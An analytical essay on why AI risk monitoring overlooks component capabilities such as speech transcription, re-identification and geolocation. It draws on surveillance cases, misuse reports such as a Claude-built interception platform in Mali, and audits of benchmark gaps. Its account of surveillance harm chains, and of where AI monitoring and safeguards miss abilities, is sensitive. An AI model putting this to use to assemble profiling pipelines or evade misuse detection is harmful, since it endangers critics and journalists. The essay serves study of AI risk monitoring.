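# Why AI risk monitoring overlooks ordinary component capabilities that enable harm

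## What component capabilities are and how AI risk is monitored

Artificial intelligence (AI) risk monitoring means repeatedly measuring AI's abilities, uses and harms in order to warn people or trigger action. AI developers, government institutes, academic groups and international bodies all do this work. The formal rules concentrate on a few severe dangers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) takes four from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control of AI.

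AI systems also have many plainer abilities, such as transcribing recordings, matching two records that belong to one person, and estimating where someone took a photograph. Each is a component capability, an ability that performs one step of a larger operation and does little harm alone. That operation can be benign, such as handling a hospital's paperwork, or harmful, such as compiling a secret police file.

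### The steps of one operation

Suppose that a state security service can tap its country's phone network and wants to find callers who criticize the government. Its staff must do roughly the following:

1. Intercept the calls and store the recordings.
2. Turn the speech into text.
3. Translate the text, if they do not know the language.
4. Search the text for names, phrases or opinions.
5. Work out who was speaking.
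6. Find out where that person is.
7. Write up a file and act on it, by questioning, closer surveillance or arrest.

A harm chain is the ordered series of steps an actor must complete to cause a given harm. In the chain from phone interception to arrest, AI can transcribe, translate, search, match voices to people and draft the file. Interception still requires access to the phone network, and arrest requires police officers.

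Journalists and companies have documented most of these steps in real operations. Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) reported in *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, for the Associated Press, that the Israeli military gathers phone calls, texts and audio messages on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, then transcribes and translates them. An intelligence officer told the reporters that he searched the text for terms and patterns, such as people giving each other directions. The military could then check the results against its own AI systems to pinpoint locations, with the aim of finding militants.

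A case from Mali comes closer to a search for critics. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a lone consultant who used the company's Claude models to build an interception platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards. It can recognize a voice across different SIM cards, match people against the national biometric registry and generate a dossier on any phone number. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented that Malian security services detained and abducted opposition figures and journalists. Claude wrote software for the platform but did not read the dossiers. Other models, running on local machines, do the daily work.

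Speech transcription, one of these steps, automatically converts recorded speech into text. Its accuracy is usually measured by the word error rate, which is the number of words wrongly substituted, dropped or inserted, divided by the number of words spoken. If a speaker says twenty words and the program gets one wrong, drops one and adds one, the rate is 3/20, or 15 percent. Such errors carry over into later steps. OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its transcription model, can add text that nobody said. One Israeli officer told Mednick and colleagues that he had seen targeting mistakes caused by faulty machine translation from Arabic to Hebrew.

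Searching and matching require two measures, because a program can report false matches and miss true ones. Precision is the share of reported matches that are right, and recall is the share of true matches that the program finds. If the call archive contains 1,000 critics and a search flags 200 callers, 150 of them correctly, its precision is 75 percent and its recall is 15 percent. That may be good enough for a service that is willing to harass 50 innocent people.

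Re-identification means linking unnamed data, images or writing to a particular person, or to other material from the same person. For example, someone might recognize the same voice in calls from two SIM cards. Geolocation here means only using what a photograph shows to estimate where it was taken, although in intelligence work the term covers any way of locating a person or device.

### When a component becomes an enabling one

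A bottleneck is the step in a harm chain that most limits its output or success. Disk space was once the bottleneck for Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, the unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. Using Microsoft's Azure cloud, it began storing the calls of millions of people. Leaked documents suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though outsiders cannot tell how much of it belongs to the unit. Microsoft said it was not aware of any surveillance of civilians through its services, and the army denied that Microsoft stores or processes data for it.

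Storage is not an AI capability, but once a surveillance service can store everything, the time it takes to listen becomes the obstacle. A person listening for 2,000 hours a year would need 100,000 years to get through 200 million hours of audio. Transcription and text search remove that limit, which makes them enabling components, meaning component capabilities whose improvement makes a harmful operation newly practical, cheaper or larger in scale. Language models have also changed the search itself. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, they can interpret colloquial or allusive language and synthesize thousands of documents, whereas older tools could read intercepted messages only in isolation.

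Not everybody uses "bottleneck" so strictly. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind paper about hacking, apply the word to any stage of an attack that presents significant hurdles, so that one attack can have several. The stricter sense is more useful here, because a cheaper step changes little while another step still holds the operation back. (How much it changes depends on how the chances of success at each step multiply.)

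An ability can therefore be an enabling component for one actor and worthless to another. A state that already taps the phone network gains a great deal from cheap transcription, while a jealous neighbor with no recordings gains nothing. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, bases its definition of danger on this point. An ability counts as dangerous once it substantially loosens one of the limits that had kept a plausible harm out of reach, regardless of how impressive it is.

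Murray and colleagues note that a capability may pose a risk below the level of concern alone but above it when combined with another. Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) reached a similar view from the evidence in Anthropic's report. In *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, which is about governments that harass exiles, they want AI companies to look for more than obvious words of repression. According to the Chinese-language summary *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), they would flag monitoring a community, locating people, profiling their weaknesses and inferring their politics when these all appear in the same place, since any one of them alone could be marketing work.

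### Four instruments of monitoring

*Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, distinguishes measurement, which gathers information to reduce uncertainty, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement over time in a common format. By that standard, a single test is not monitoring. Most monitoring of AI risk relies on four instruments.

The first is testing. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Broader capability tests include red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its flaws, and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with the model's help. Test results can be hard to use. Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges, and it solved 11, but they argue that defenders cannot decide where to spend money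 from such a score alone. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the European Commission's AI Watch project also concluded that benchmarks alone do not give policymakers an appropriate way to judge what AI can do.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. The developer should use the test results to decide whether to release the model, add safeguards or hold it back. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that companies intend to test models during training, before deployment and after deployment. According to Murray and colleagues, however, the policies set thresholds for a model's capabilities but not for the resulting risks.

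Linking a capability to a risk requires risk modeling, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines as laying out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, then estimating how likely and how bad the outcome is. Practice has lagged, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 4 percent for risk modeling. The company received a little credit for considering "special use cases" but showed no sign of mapping step-by-step paths to harm. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 call for risk assessments but leave the methods largely undefined, and that experts have not agreed on what the state of the art is.

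Incident databases start with harm that has happened or nearly happened. They turn reports, often news stories, into records that people can count and sort. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs one such database. Its entry on the Israeli call archive, *Microsoft Cloud and AI Tools Used in Israeli Mass Surveillance* (2025), presents a Guardian article and labels the case an "AI Incident" on the grounds that the processing of intercepted calls led directly to deaths and violations of rights. A database built from news would have had no record of the archive if no journalist had written about it.

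The last instrument is the misuse report, in which an AI company describes what it caught customers doing. The company examines account activity, then publishes case studies, bans accounts and warns other companies. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers seven areas of harm, from fraud to surveillance. Such reports can show what no test can, including who wanted the ability and for what purpose, but each is limited to what one company can see. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that some actors had moved to open-source models when the company's safeguards hindered them. The platform stayed in place after Anthropic banned the Malian consultant.

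Anthropic also chose its cases for being the "most notable and novel" and states that they are not typical misuse, so they can't be used to estimate how often each ability appears. A count would be better, and the company has made one for hacking. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes an analysis of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity and sorted by attack technique.

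### Two claims, and four ways to overlook an ability

The explanation being tested consists of two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that risk monitoring covers enabling components too little, given how much they contribute to harm. The second is that research prestige, the choice of benchmarks and news attention are among the causes of this gap.

Some evidence for the first claim comes from hacking. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and compared the stages of an attack with the tests available. Testers had paid far more attention to exploiting software flaws than to reconnaissance, evading detection and keeping a foothold in a network, where AI models showed significant potential. Anthropic's analysts similarly complain that commentators dwell on AI-written exploits when the risk extends across the whole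 attack. Both observations come from companies with a view of their own products, and neither measures harm done. Two monitors noticed the gap, which also counts against any strong version of the claim.

It is hard to show that an ability gets less attention than it warrants, because that requires an estimate of how much it contributes to harm, and Murray and colleagues describe a lack of data on harm directly linked to AI. One can still make a rough comparison by checking whether abilities with a documented role in serious harm have a regular test, a threshold or a category in the incident records. If they usually do, the first claim, that such abilities get too little attention, is wrong.

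The second claim has serious competing explanations. Secrecy could be one. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* finds that intelligence agencies use such tools almost entirely in secret, which prevents outsiders from monitoring most of that use. Monitors may also deliberately choose to spend scarce testing effort on catastrophes. Prestige and news attention add to these explanations only where the harm is public, testing would take few resources, and monitors still look elsewhere.

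"Unglamorous" describes how people regard an ability, not how hard it was to build. Engineers worked on speech recognition for decades, and software that can follow dialect over a bad phone line is a considerable achievement. An unglamorous ability may also still need a recent, capable model. The surveillance operations in Anthropic's report ran on Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which are capable general models, though not the company's most powerful ones. Anthropic wrote that one Chinese operation, which turned foreign news into government briefings, displayed no novel capabilities and stood out for its place in the bureaucracy. Klein told Axios that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target.

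Monitors can overlook a component capability in four ways, and the remedies differ. One way is to never notice it. After Edward Snowden leaked files from the US National Security Agency in 2013, a presidential review group and a federal privacy board published detailed accounts of the agency's surveillance. The Intercept (2015) found that neither account mentioned speech recognition, although the secret budget submitted to Congress did. A second way is to notice a capability but not measure it, as with the neglected stages of hacking.

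A team may also publish a test for an ability and never run it again as models improve, so the old score makes the risk look lower than it is. Finally, monitors may measure an ability but tie the result to no action, a problem that more testing would not fix. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), based partly on interviews with 16 experts, reports that evaluations do not always change what companies do or whether they release a model.

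The three cases to sort by this scheme are re-identification, speech transcription and geolocation. The classification can depend on who is monitoring. For example, a spy agency may test its own transcription software every month while its overseers do not know the software exists.

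## How one cheap step can make a harmful operation practical

Suppose that a harmful operation has five steps, that all five must succeed, and that success at one step has no effect on the odds at the others. The chance that the whole operation succeeds is the product of the separate chances:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

If four steps of an operation each work nine times out of ten and the fifth works one time in twenty, the whole operation succeeds about 3.3 percent of the time. The table shows how that rate changes when one step or another improves. All of these numbers are invented.

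| State of the chain | Chance that all five steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Four steps at 0.9, one at 0.05 | 3.3% |
| One strong step rises to 0.99, weak step stays at 0.05 | 3.6% |
| Weak step rises to 0.5, the others stay at 0.9 | 33% |
| Weak step rises to 0.95, the others stay at 0.9 | 62% |
| Weak step at 0.95, one other step rises to 0.99 | 69% |

In the original chain, raising a step from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts its errors by a factor of ten but adds only a third of a percentage point to the operation's chance of success. Raising the weak step to 0.5 makes the operation ten times as likely to succeed, even though that step still fails half the time. Improving a step multiplies the overall chance by the ratio of the step's new chance to its old one. A step that already works 90 percent of the time can therefore raise the overall chance by at most about a ninth, while a step that works 5 percent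 of the time can multiply it by up to 20.

The last two rows show that once the formerly weak step reaches 0.95, the four steps at 0.9 become the bottleneck. Improving one of them from 0.9 to 0.99 now adds six percentage points, compared with a third of a point before. A monitor who correctly dismissed that improvement earlier would be wrong to dismiss it now.

Volume follows a different formula. When many cases pass through a sequence of steps, each with its own staff or machines, the slowest step sets the output:

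Output = the smallest of c₁, c₂, … cₙ

Here each c is the number of cases that a step can handle in a day. The following figures for the phone-tapping service are invented. It intercepts a million calls a day, its listeners can transcribe 2,000 of them, a text search flags one transcript in a hundred, and its analysts can read 500 flagged transcripts. The listeners are the bottleneck, because their work yields only 20 flagged calls a day. Software that transcribed all million calls would produce 10,000 flagged ones, of which the analysts could read 500. Transcription would grow 500-fold, but the number of flagged calls read would grow only 25-fold, because the analysts would become the bottleneck. The service's best purchase might then be a tool that ranks or summarizes flagged calls, which would have been nearly useless when there were only 20 a day.

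### O-rings and Amdahl's law

Economists know the multiplication of chances as the O-ring model. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named it after the seals that malfunctioned on the space shuttle Challenger, one component among thousands. His formula for a firm's expected output is

E(y) = k^α × (q₁q₂…qₙ) × nB

where n is the number of tasks, k is capital, α is the exponent that fixes how strongly output depends on capital, and B is the output per worker, with one unit of capital, if everybody performs perfectly. Each q is the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, one worker's performance of one task. A q of 0.95 could describe a worker who ruins the product one time in twenty, or one who always knocks 5 percent off its value. Kremer assumes that different workers' mistakes are independent, as in the five-step example.

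In this model, the value of improving one task rises with the quality of all the others. Firms with excellent workers in every other task will therefore bid the most for an excellent worker in the last one, which is Kremer's explanation for why skilled people end up working together. Similarly, a better component in a harm chain helps most the actors who are already good at the other steps. Suppose a chain has five steps, and the fifth step's probability of success rises from 0.05 to 0.5. Any actor becomes ten times as likely to complete the chain, but the absolute gain depends on the other four steps. An actor who succeeds at each of those with probability 0.9 gains about 30 percentage points, enough to become dangerous, while one who succeeds at each with probability 0.3 gains less than half a point.

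Kremer also considers tasks done in sequence, where workers can spot a mistake and stop before wasting more effort. His example is Rembrandt's studio, where one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands. The best workers belong at the end because a mistake there ruins more finished work. By the same reasoning, a surveillance service can use cheap, unreliable software for its early steps if somebody competent checks the file before the police act on it.

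Amdahl's law deals with time. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect at IBM, argued in 1967 that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that can use them. The usual formula is

Speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of the original time that the improved part took and s is how many times faster that part has become. Suppose that one investigator needs 100 hours for a case and spends 80 of them listening to recordings. If software makes the listening a thousand times faster, the case takes 20.08 hours, so the investigator works almost five times as fast. Even instant transcription could not beat five, since the other 20 hours remain. Had listening taken only 5 of the 100 hours, the same software would have made the work about 5 percent faster. To predict the effect, one has to know where the hours went as well as how good the software is.

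Amdahl's law fits an operation in which the same people do every step and can use the time they save on one step for the others. If each step has its own staff, the slowest-step formula fits better.

### Where the arithmetic fails

Many operations have more than one way past an obstacle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service can identify a caller by voice, which works 5 percent of the time, or by finding out where the phone is at night, which works 40 percent of the time. If the two methods fail independently, at least one works 43 percent of the time (1 − 0.95 × 0.6). A tenfold improvement in voice matching, to 50 percent, raises that figure only to 70 percent, so someone who tested voice matching alone would greatly overestimate how much the improvement mattered. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a paper on why some countries are so much richer than others, models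 both complementary inputs and substitutes. In its model, a problem at any point can reduce the output of the whole chain when inputs complement each other, while the best producers matter most when goods substitute easily for each other.

Repeating an operation can also substitute for making it more reliable. In Kremer's model, quantity cannot replace quality within a single chain, so two mediocre chefs cannot stand in for a good one. But a firm can replicate the whole process as often as it likes, and so can a fraudster. An operation with a 3.3 percent chance of success will succeed at least once in 100 independent attempts about 96 percent of the time. Low reliability is therefore poor protection against an actor whose attempts cost almost nothing, though it protects much better if one failure alerts the police.

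Failures can also cluster. A bad phone line causes errors in the transcript, the translation and the voice match on the same call. If four steps each succeed 90 percent of the time, all four succeed on 66 percent of calls when their failures are independent, but on 90 percent when they always fail on the same calls. Multiplying the success rates in that case understates the operation's reliability.

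Improvements also tend to arrive together, because one general-purpose model may perform several steps. This is a serious argument against concentrating on single components. If each of twenty steps succeeds 90 percent of the time, the whole chain succeeds 12 percent of the time. If a better model raises every step to 99 percent, the chain succeeds 82 percent of the time. A long chain like this has no weak step to find, and a broad test of general reliability might give better warning than twenty narrow ones.

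The people involved also adapt. Callers who learn that a service transcribes everything may move to encrypted apps or start speaking in allusions, which makes interception and search harder. The service can rebuild the operation around the step that has become cheap, for instance by recording everybody instead of choosing suspects first. Success rates measured before the step became cheap then no longer apply to either side. The formulas are a reasonable way to decide which step to examine more closely, but not to forecast the number of victims.

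### Why cost matters apart from accuracy

A police force could always follow one person around the clock if it was willing to spend enough. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) calculated the cost for US federal agents to do this for 28 days, at $50 an hour per agent. Covert pursuit costs $184,800 because it takes five cars, so that one can follow whichever way the suspect turns. Using one car to follow a radio beeper costs $70,760. A GPS tracker wired to the suspect's car costs $240, most of it for the agents who install and remove the device. The cheapest phone company in their comparison charged $30 to locate a customer's phone for the whole period.

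At those prices, following a million people for four weeks would cost about $185 billion by car, $240 million by GPS and $30 million by phone. A large government could easily afford to track that many people by phone, while no police force could afford to follow them by car.

The tracker's advantage over the five cars was mainly its price, which was lower by a factor of 770, rather than its accuracy. A tracker shows only where a car is, while agents on foot can see that they are following the right person and can arrest a suspect in the act. A test of whether the police can follow a suspect for four weeks would not detect the fall in price, because both the five cars and the tracker would pass. A safety policy that counts only "net new" abilities would leave it out for the same reason.

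Lawyers noticed this problem before AI developers did. In *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case about 28 days of GPS tracking, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." Bankston and Soltani used this idea to propose a rule of thumb for courts, that a technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it cuts the cost of surveillance to a tenth or less. The beeper does not meet that test because it costs more than a third as much as the five cars, but GPS easily does, at about a three-hundredth of the cost of the beeper. Bankston and Soltani concede that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. A monitor could still apply a similar rule to AI if someone recorded the cost of each case as well as the system's accuracy.

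Their estimates leave out the price of the equipment and, more importantly here, the cost of reviewing the locations afterward. Four weeks of movements for a million people are of little use to a service whose analysts can read only a few hundred files. When tracking becomes cheap, analysis becomes the bottleneck, as it did with cheap transcription in the phone example.

Data collection has meanwhile kept growing. According to The Flaw's *Surveillance Technologies*, Flock Safety, an American company, scans twenty billion vehicles a month into a searchable nationwide database, and its AI generates matches and sends alerts to police. At that volume, even if one scan in a million led to a false alert (a hypothetical rate), police would receive 20,000 false alerts a month.

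### The 2026 dispute over domestic surveillance

The cost of analysis was central to a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The US District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In fall 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and let the department use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

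Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the surveillance restriction in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be innocuous, he argued, but powerful AI can assemble them into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life," automatically and at massive scale. He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, but wrote that where mass domestic surveillance is legal, this is only because the law has not caught up.

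The Defense Department's purchases of personal data are well documented. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026), filed by two civil liberties groups in support of Anthropic, cites a memorandum from the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the department. The agency acknowledged that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. Its staff needed only internal approval to search the data. Other parts of the department bought access to records that can reveal a person's web browsing.

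If Amodei is right, collecting data was already cheap, and the bottleneck was assembling it into profiles. The evidence about assembly is weaker. The ACLU and CDT write that AI can process in moments what once took dozens of analysts weeks or months, but both are advocacy groups, and Amodei's statement gives no figures for cost or accuracy. His argument requires only that imperfect profiles be cheap enough to make of everyone, and a monitor could measure what they cost.

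The department replied through its spokesman Sean Parnell that it had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans" and that such surveillance is illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Hegseth demanded access for "every LAWFUL purpose" and accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, objected that its terms would restrict the department more than the law does. This objection rests on the respectable principle that legislators and courts, not a software supplier, should decide what surveillance is allowed. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

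However, the reply does not address the concern about combining records. If "mass surveillance" means only what the law forbids, the department could keep a promise to obey the law and still combine records it bought lawfully, which was the practice that worried Amodei. Both sides could be telling the truth and still disagree about whether combining such records counts as surveillance.

In a March 2 update to *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's competitor OpenAI announced new contract language that rules out domestic surveillance of US persons with its tools, including through commercially acquired personal data. The department thus accepted in writing that purchased records can be a means of surveillance, which is a good part of what Amodei had argued. The wording still leaves some room, because the clauses printed in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) forbid "deliberate" tracking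 and "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance. EFF, a digital rights group, called "deliberate" a red flag because agencies often rely on incidental or purchased data to get around stronger privacy protections.

By then, President Trump had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. He gave the order on February 27, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that can bar a supplier from sensitive military systems. The federal appeals court in Washington said in April that Anthropic's refusal over surveillance and autonomous warfare had prompted the designation. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reproduced the order. In August the district court in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. But in September the appeals court upheld a designation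 under a separate statute, with one judge dissenting, as Stanciuc reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. The lawsuits concern retaliation, procedure and the secretary's authority, so a final ruling may not address how dangerous AI profiling is.

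According to the California order, Anthropic's restrictions on the department were purely contractual. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not view the department's prompts. Claude Gov, its version for national security customers, recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. A misuse report like the one that exposed the Malian interception platform depends on access to such data.

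### Dividing the blame

Suppose an agency compiles profiles in this way and uses them to harass its critics. A broker sold the location data, an AI developer supplied a general-purpose model, an analyst ran the searches and an officer knocked on the critics' doors. If any one of the four had refused and nobody had replaced them, the harassment would not have happened. The usual test of responsibility is whether the harm would have happened without a given contribution. By that test, each of the four is responsible for all of the harm, so their shares add up to 400 percent.

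Measuring each contribution separately leads to a similar difficulty. Suppose an operation has two steps, transcription and search, and the chance of success at each improves from 10 to 80 percent. The chance that the whole operation succeeds rises from 1 to 64 percent. If transcription improves first, it raises that chance from 1 to 8 percent, and search then adds the remaining 56 points. If search improves first, it adds 7 points and transcription adds 56. The same improvement appears to contribute eight times as much when it comes second.

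The Shapley value, a standard way in game theory to split such a total, averages each step's contribution over every possible order and gives each step 31.5 points. This is a fair convention for sharing credit, but it doesn't help predict what the next improvement will do. Ratios are more consistent, because each improvement multiplies the chance of success by eight whichever comes first, provided the steps are independent. But an eightfold rise from 1 percent adds far fewer victims than an eightfold rise from 8 percent.

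The order in which components arrive can therefore mislead monitors who look at one product at a time. A component that arrives while the rest of the chain is weak will seem harmless when they test it, and its developer can truthfully report that it added very little, while whoever completes the chain gets the blame. The Malian platform needed Claude, the local models, the phone network and the biometric registry, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to an abduction.

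We can answer the narrower question of how much more a particular actor could do if this one step became better or cheaper and every other step stayed as it is today. For hacking, Rodriguez and colleagues' comparison of cyberattack stages is a start on gathering the necessary figures. For surveillance, we would need success rates and costs for every step from the intercepted call to the arrest, including steps that nobody has thought worth benchmarking.

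## How the choice of benchmarks leaves components unmeasured

A benchmark helps people compare AI models only while some models score higher on it than others. People monitoring for harm need to know when an ability has become good, cheap and common enough to use, which may happen long after the best models have stopped differing on it. Most benchmarks serve to compare models, and information that matters for monitoring harm is lost at each stage from a benchmark's creation to its retirement.

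### Proposal and adoption

University groups and AI companies both propose benchmarks, and their choice of tasks can leave components unmeasured. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google project, collected elementary mistakes by AI models that had spread on social media, sorted them into types and added new questions of each type. It kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and the failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it excludes any task that all five models always got right, however useful that task might be to a fraudster or a secret police force.

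Developers then decide which benchmarks to report. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found 190 benchmarks in 61 documents that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. Few appeared in every developer's documents. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) lists 23 benchmarks from the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, but only MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, appeared for all five companies. None of the 23 benchmarks measures how well a model transcribes speech, works out where a photograph was taken or matches records to people.

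Prestige is one motive for these choices, but convenience alone explains many of them. A developer who reports results on an unfamiliar test has no rivals' scores to beat. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) adds that developers working to tight deadlines tend to reuse old tests. It gives the example of Winogender and WinoBias, which were created to test whether a model could tell which person a pronoun refers to. Because the questions pair men and women with occupations, developers began using them to measure social bias in general, and then adapted the idea for image generators. As a result, prejudice unrelated to gender and jobs went unmeasured.

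### Saturation and retirement

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer separate the best models reliably and those models are close to the highest score anyone has reached. Their index is

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions and the best model scores 95 percent. If the fifth-best scores 85 percent, the index is about 0.003, so the test still separates the leaders well. If the fifth-best scores 94 percent, the index is 0.91, close to the maximum of 1.

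Of the 60 text benchmarks the researchers analyzed, 29 had a saturation index of at least 0.7, which they class as high. This count is sensitive to how they calculated the standard error. They counted 10,000 questions as only 100, to stop a few very large tests from dominating the results. When they varied this assumption, the benchmarks stayed in roughly the same order, but only about a fifth remained in the same saturation category.

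They advise benchmark creators to decide in advance when to revise, expand or retire a benchmark. This is good advice for ranking the best models. They also point out that saturation of a valid test can be good news, because it means the models have mastered the task.

People who monitor AI for harm have reason to keep running a test after the best models have mastered it. Once several models do a task equally well, anyone who wants it done has a choice of suppliers, and monitors need to know how soon small, cheap models will catch up. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the five best models got 96 to 98 percent of answers right on a single try, while two small, fast ones, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, got 75 and 69 percent. Rerunning the same questions every few months could show how quickly the ability is spreading.

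### What a headline score leaves out

Developers usually advertise a model's best score without showing how much reasoning effort it took. Kelly and colleagues, unusually, report results at several levels of effort. They grouped their questions into families of four close variants and estimated how often a model would answer all four correctly four times in a row. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did so on 97.5 percent of the mathematical and symbolic families at high reasoning effort, but on only 55.1 percent at low effort. On the vision families, its score fell only from 69.9 to 66.8 percent. Someone with a million photographs to sort could therefore use the cheaper, low-effort setting and lose little reliability, but nobody could tell this from the high-effort score alone.

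An average can also conceal which people an ability works on. Suppose that a test of geolocation has 900 photographs from Europe and North America and 100 from everywhere else, and that a model places 90 percent of the first group correctly and 20 percent of the second. Its headline score is 83 percent. If its accuracy on the second group triples to 60 percent, the headline score rises only to 87 percent, although the tool has begun to work on most of the world. (These figures are invented.)

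Many benchmarks cover only English, including 44 of the 60 that Akhtar and colleagues studied. Rauh and colleagues note that researchers had documented worse speech recognition for some dialects, but found no tools for assessing such disparities in generative AI. Even a complete set of word error rates would not show whether a faulty transcript is good enough to search.

A percentage also doesn't measure how often people will use the ability. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) found that 166 of 210 safety benchmarks relied mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates. It proposes multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse a given kind of harmful request by that kind's share of real queries. An older model, Claude 3 Haiku, failed to refuse 2.2 percent of test requests about self-harm and 4.9 percent of those for hateful content. Because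 requests for hateful content are also more common in practice, the expected exposure is about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate. Volume matters at least as much for a tool that matches records to people, because a small error rate can produce many false matches.

### Reviews of safety testing

Safety researchers run their own tests, which could in principle cover what general benchmarks omit. Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed more than 200 of these tests to find out what they covered. They searched two academic databases and the websites of AI policy organizations, combining terms for risks with the names of leading models. They also read developers' technical documents, followed citations and invited other researchers to submit evaluations. They included English-language evaluations from January 2018 to December 15, 2023 that someone had applied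 to a generative AI system, meaning one that produces text, images or other content.

The review identified three gaps:

- **Modality.** Most evaluations covered only text. Four covered audio output and none covered video.
- **Risk coverage.** There were 95 evaluations of toxic content and unfair representation of groups, but few of malicious use, threats to human autonomy, or social and environmental harm. Even among the 95, nearly a quarter measured the association between gender and occupation.
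- **Context.** Most evaluations examined a model's output in isolation. Few studied how people use a model or how it affects society.

Rauh and colleagues classified evaluations by the AI system's output, so their count of four audio evaluations excludes tests of speech recognition, which produces text. The count shows that safety evaluators had hardly begun to examine synthetic voices and music. The context gap matters more for component capabilities, because their danger depends on who has them and what else that person can do.

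Later audits found more tests but similar gaps. Prandi and colleagues used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the abilities and tendencies listed in the EU's code of practice. They first checked the model's judgments against those of human experts on a sample. Only 31 questions concerned offensive hacking, 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerned evading human oversight. Most of the 9,502 questions that seemed to test the processing of several kinds of media only described an image in words.

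A count of zero does not mean that nobody tests the ability, since the six benchmarks were mostly general ones and developers run specialized tests for hacking and weapons. The list of 13 capabilities is stronger evidence of a gap, because it omits re-identification, transcription and geolocation. Its nearest entry is "process multiple modalities." An auditor who checks tests against that list cannot discover that these three are missing.

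Yu and colleagues sorted their 210 safety benchmarks by how much evaluators already knew about the risk. Of these, 170 tested for a known risk in a predetermined way, 33 were designed to find new forms of an anticipated risk, and two were designed to find risks that nobody had foreseen. The remaining five covered problems that specialists had documented but safety evaluators rarely considered, such as models failing on unfamiliar kinds of data. Speech transcription resembles this last group because engineers have measured it for decades without treating it as a safety matter.

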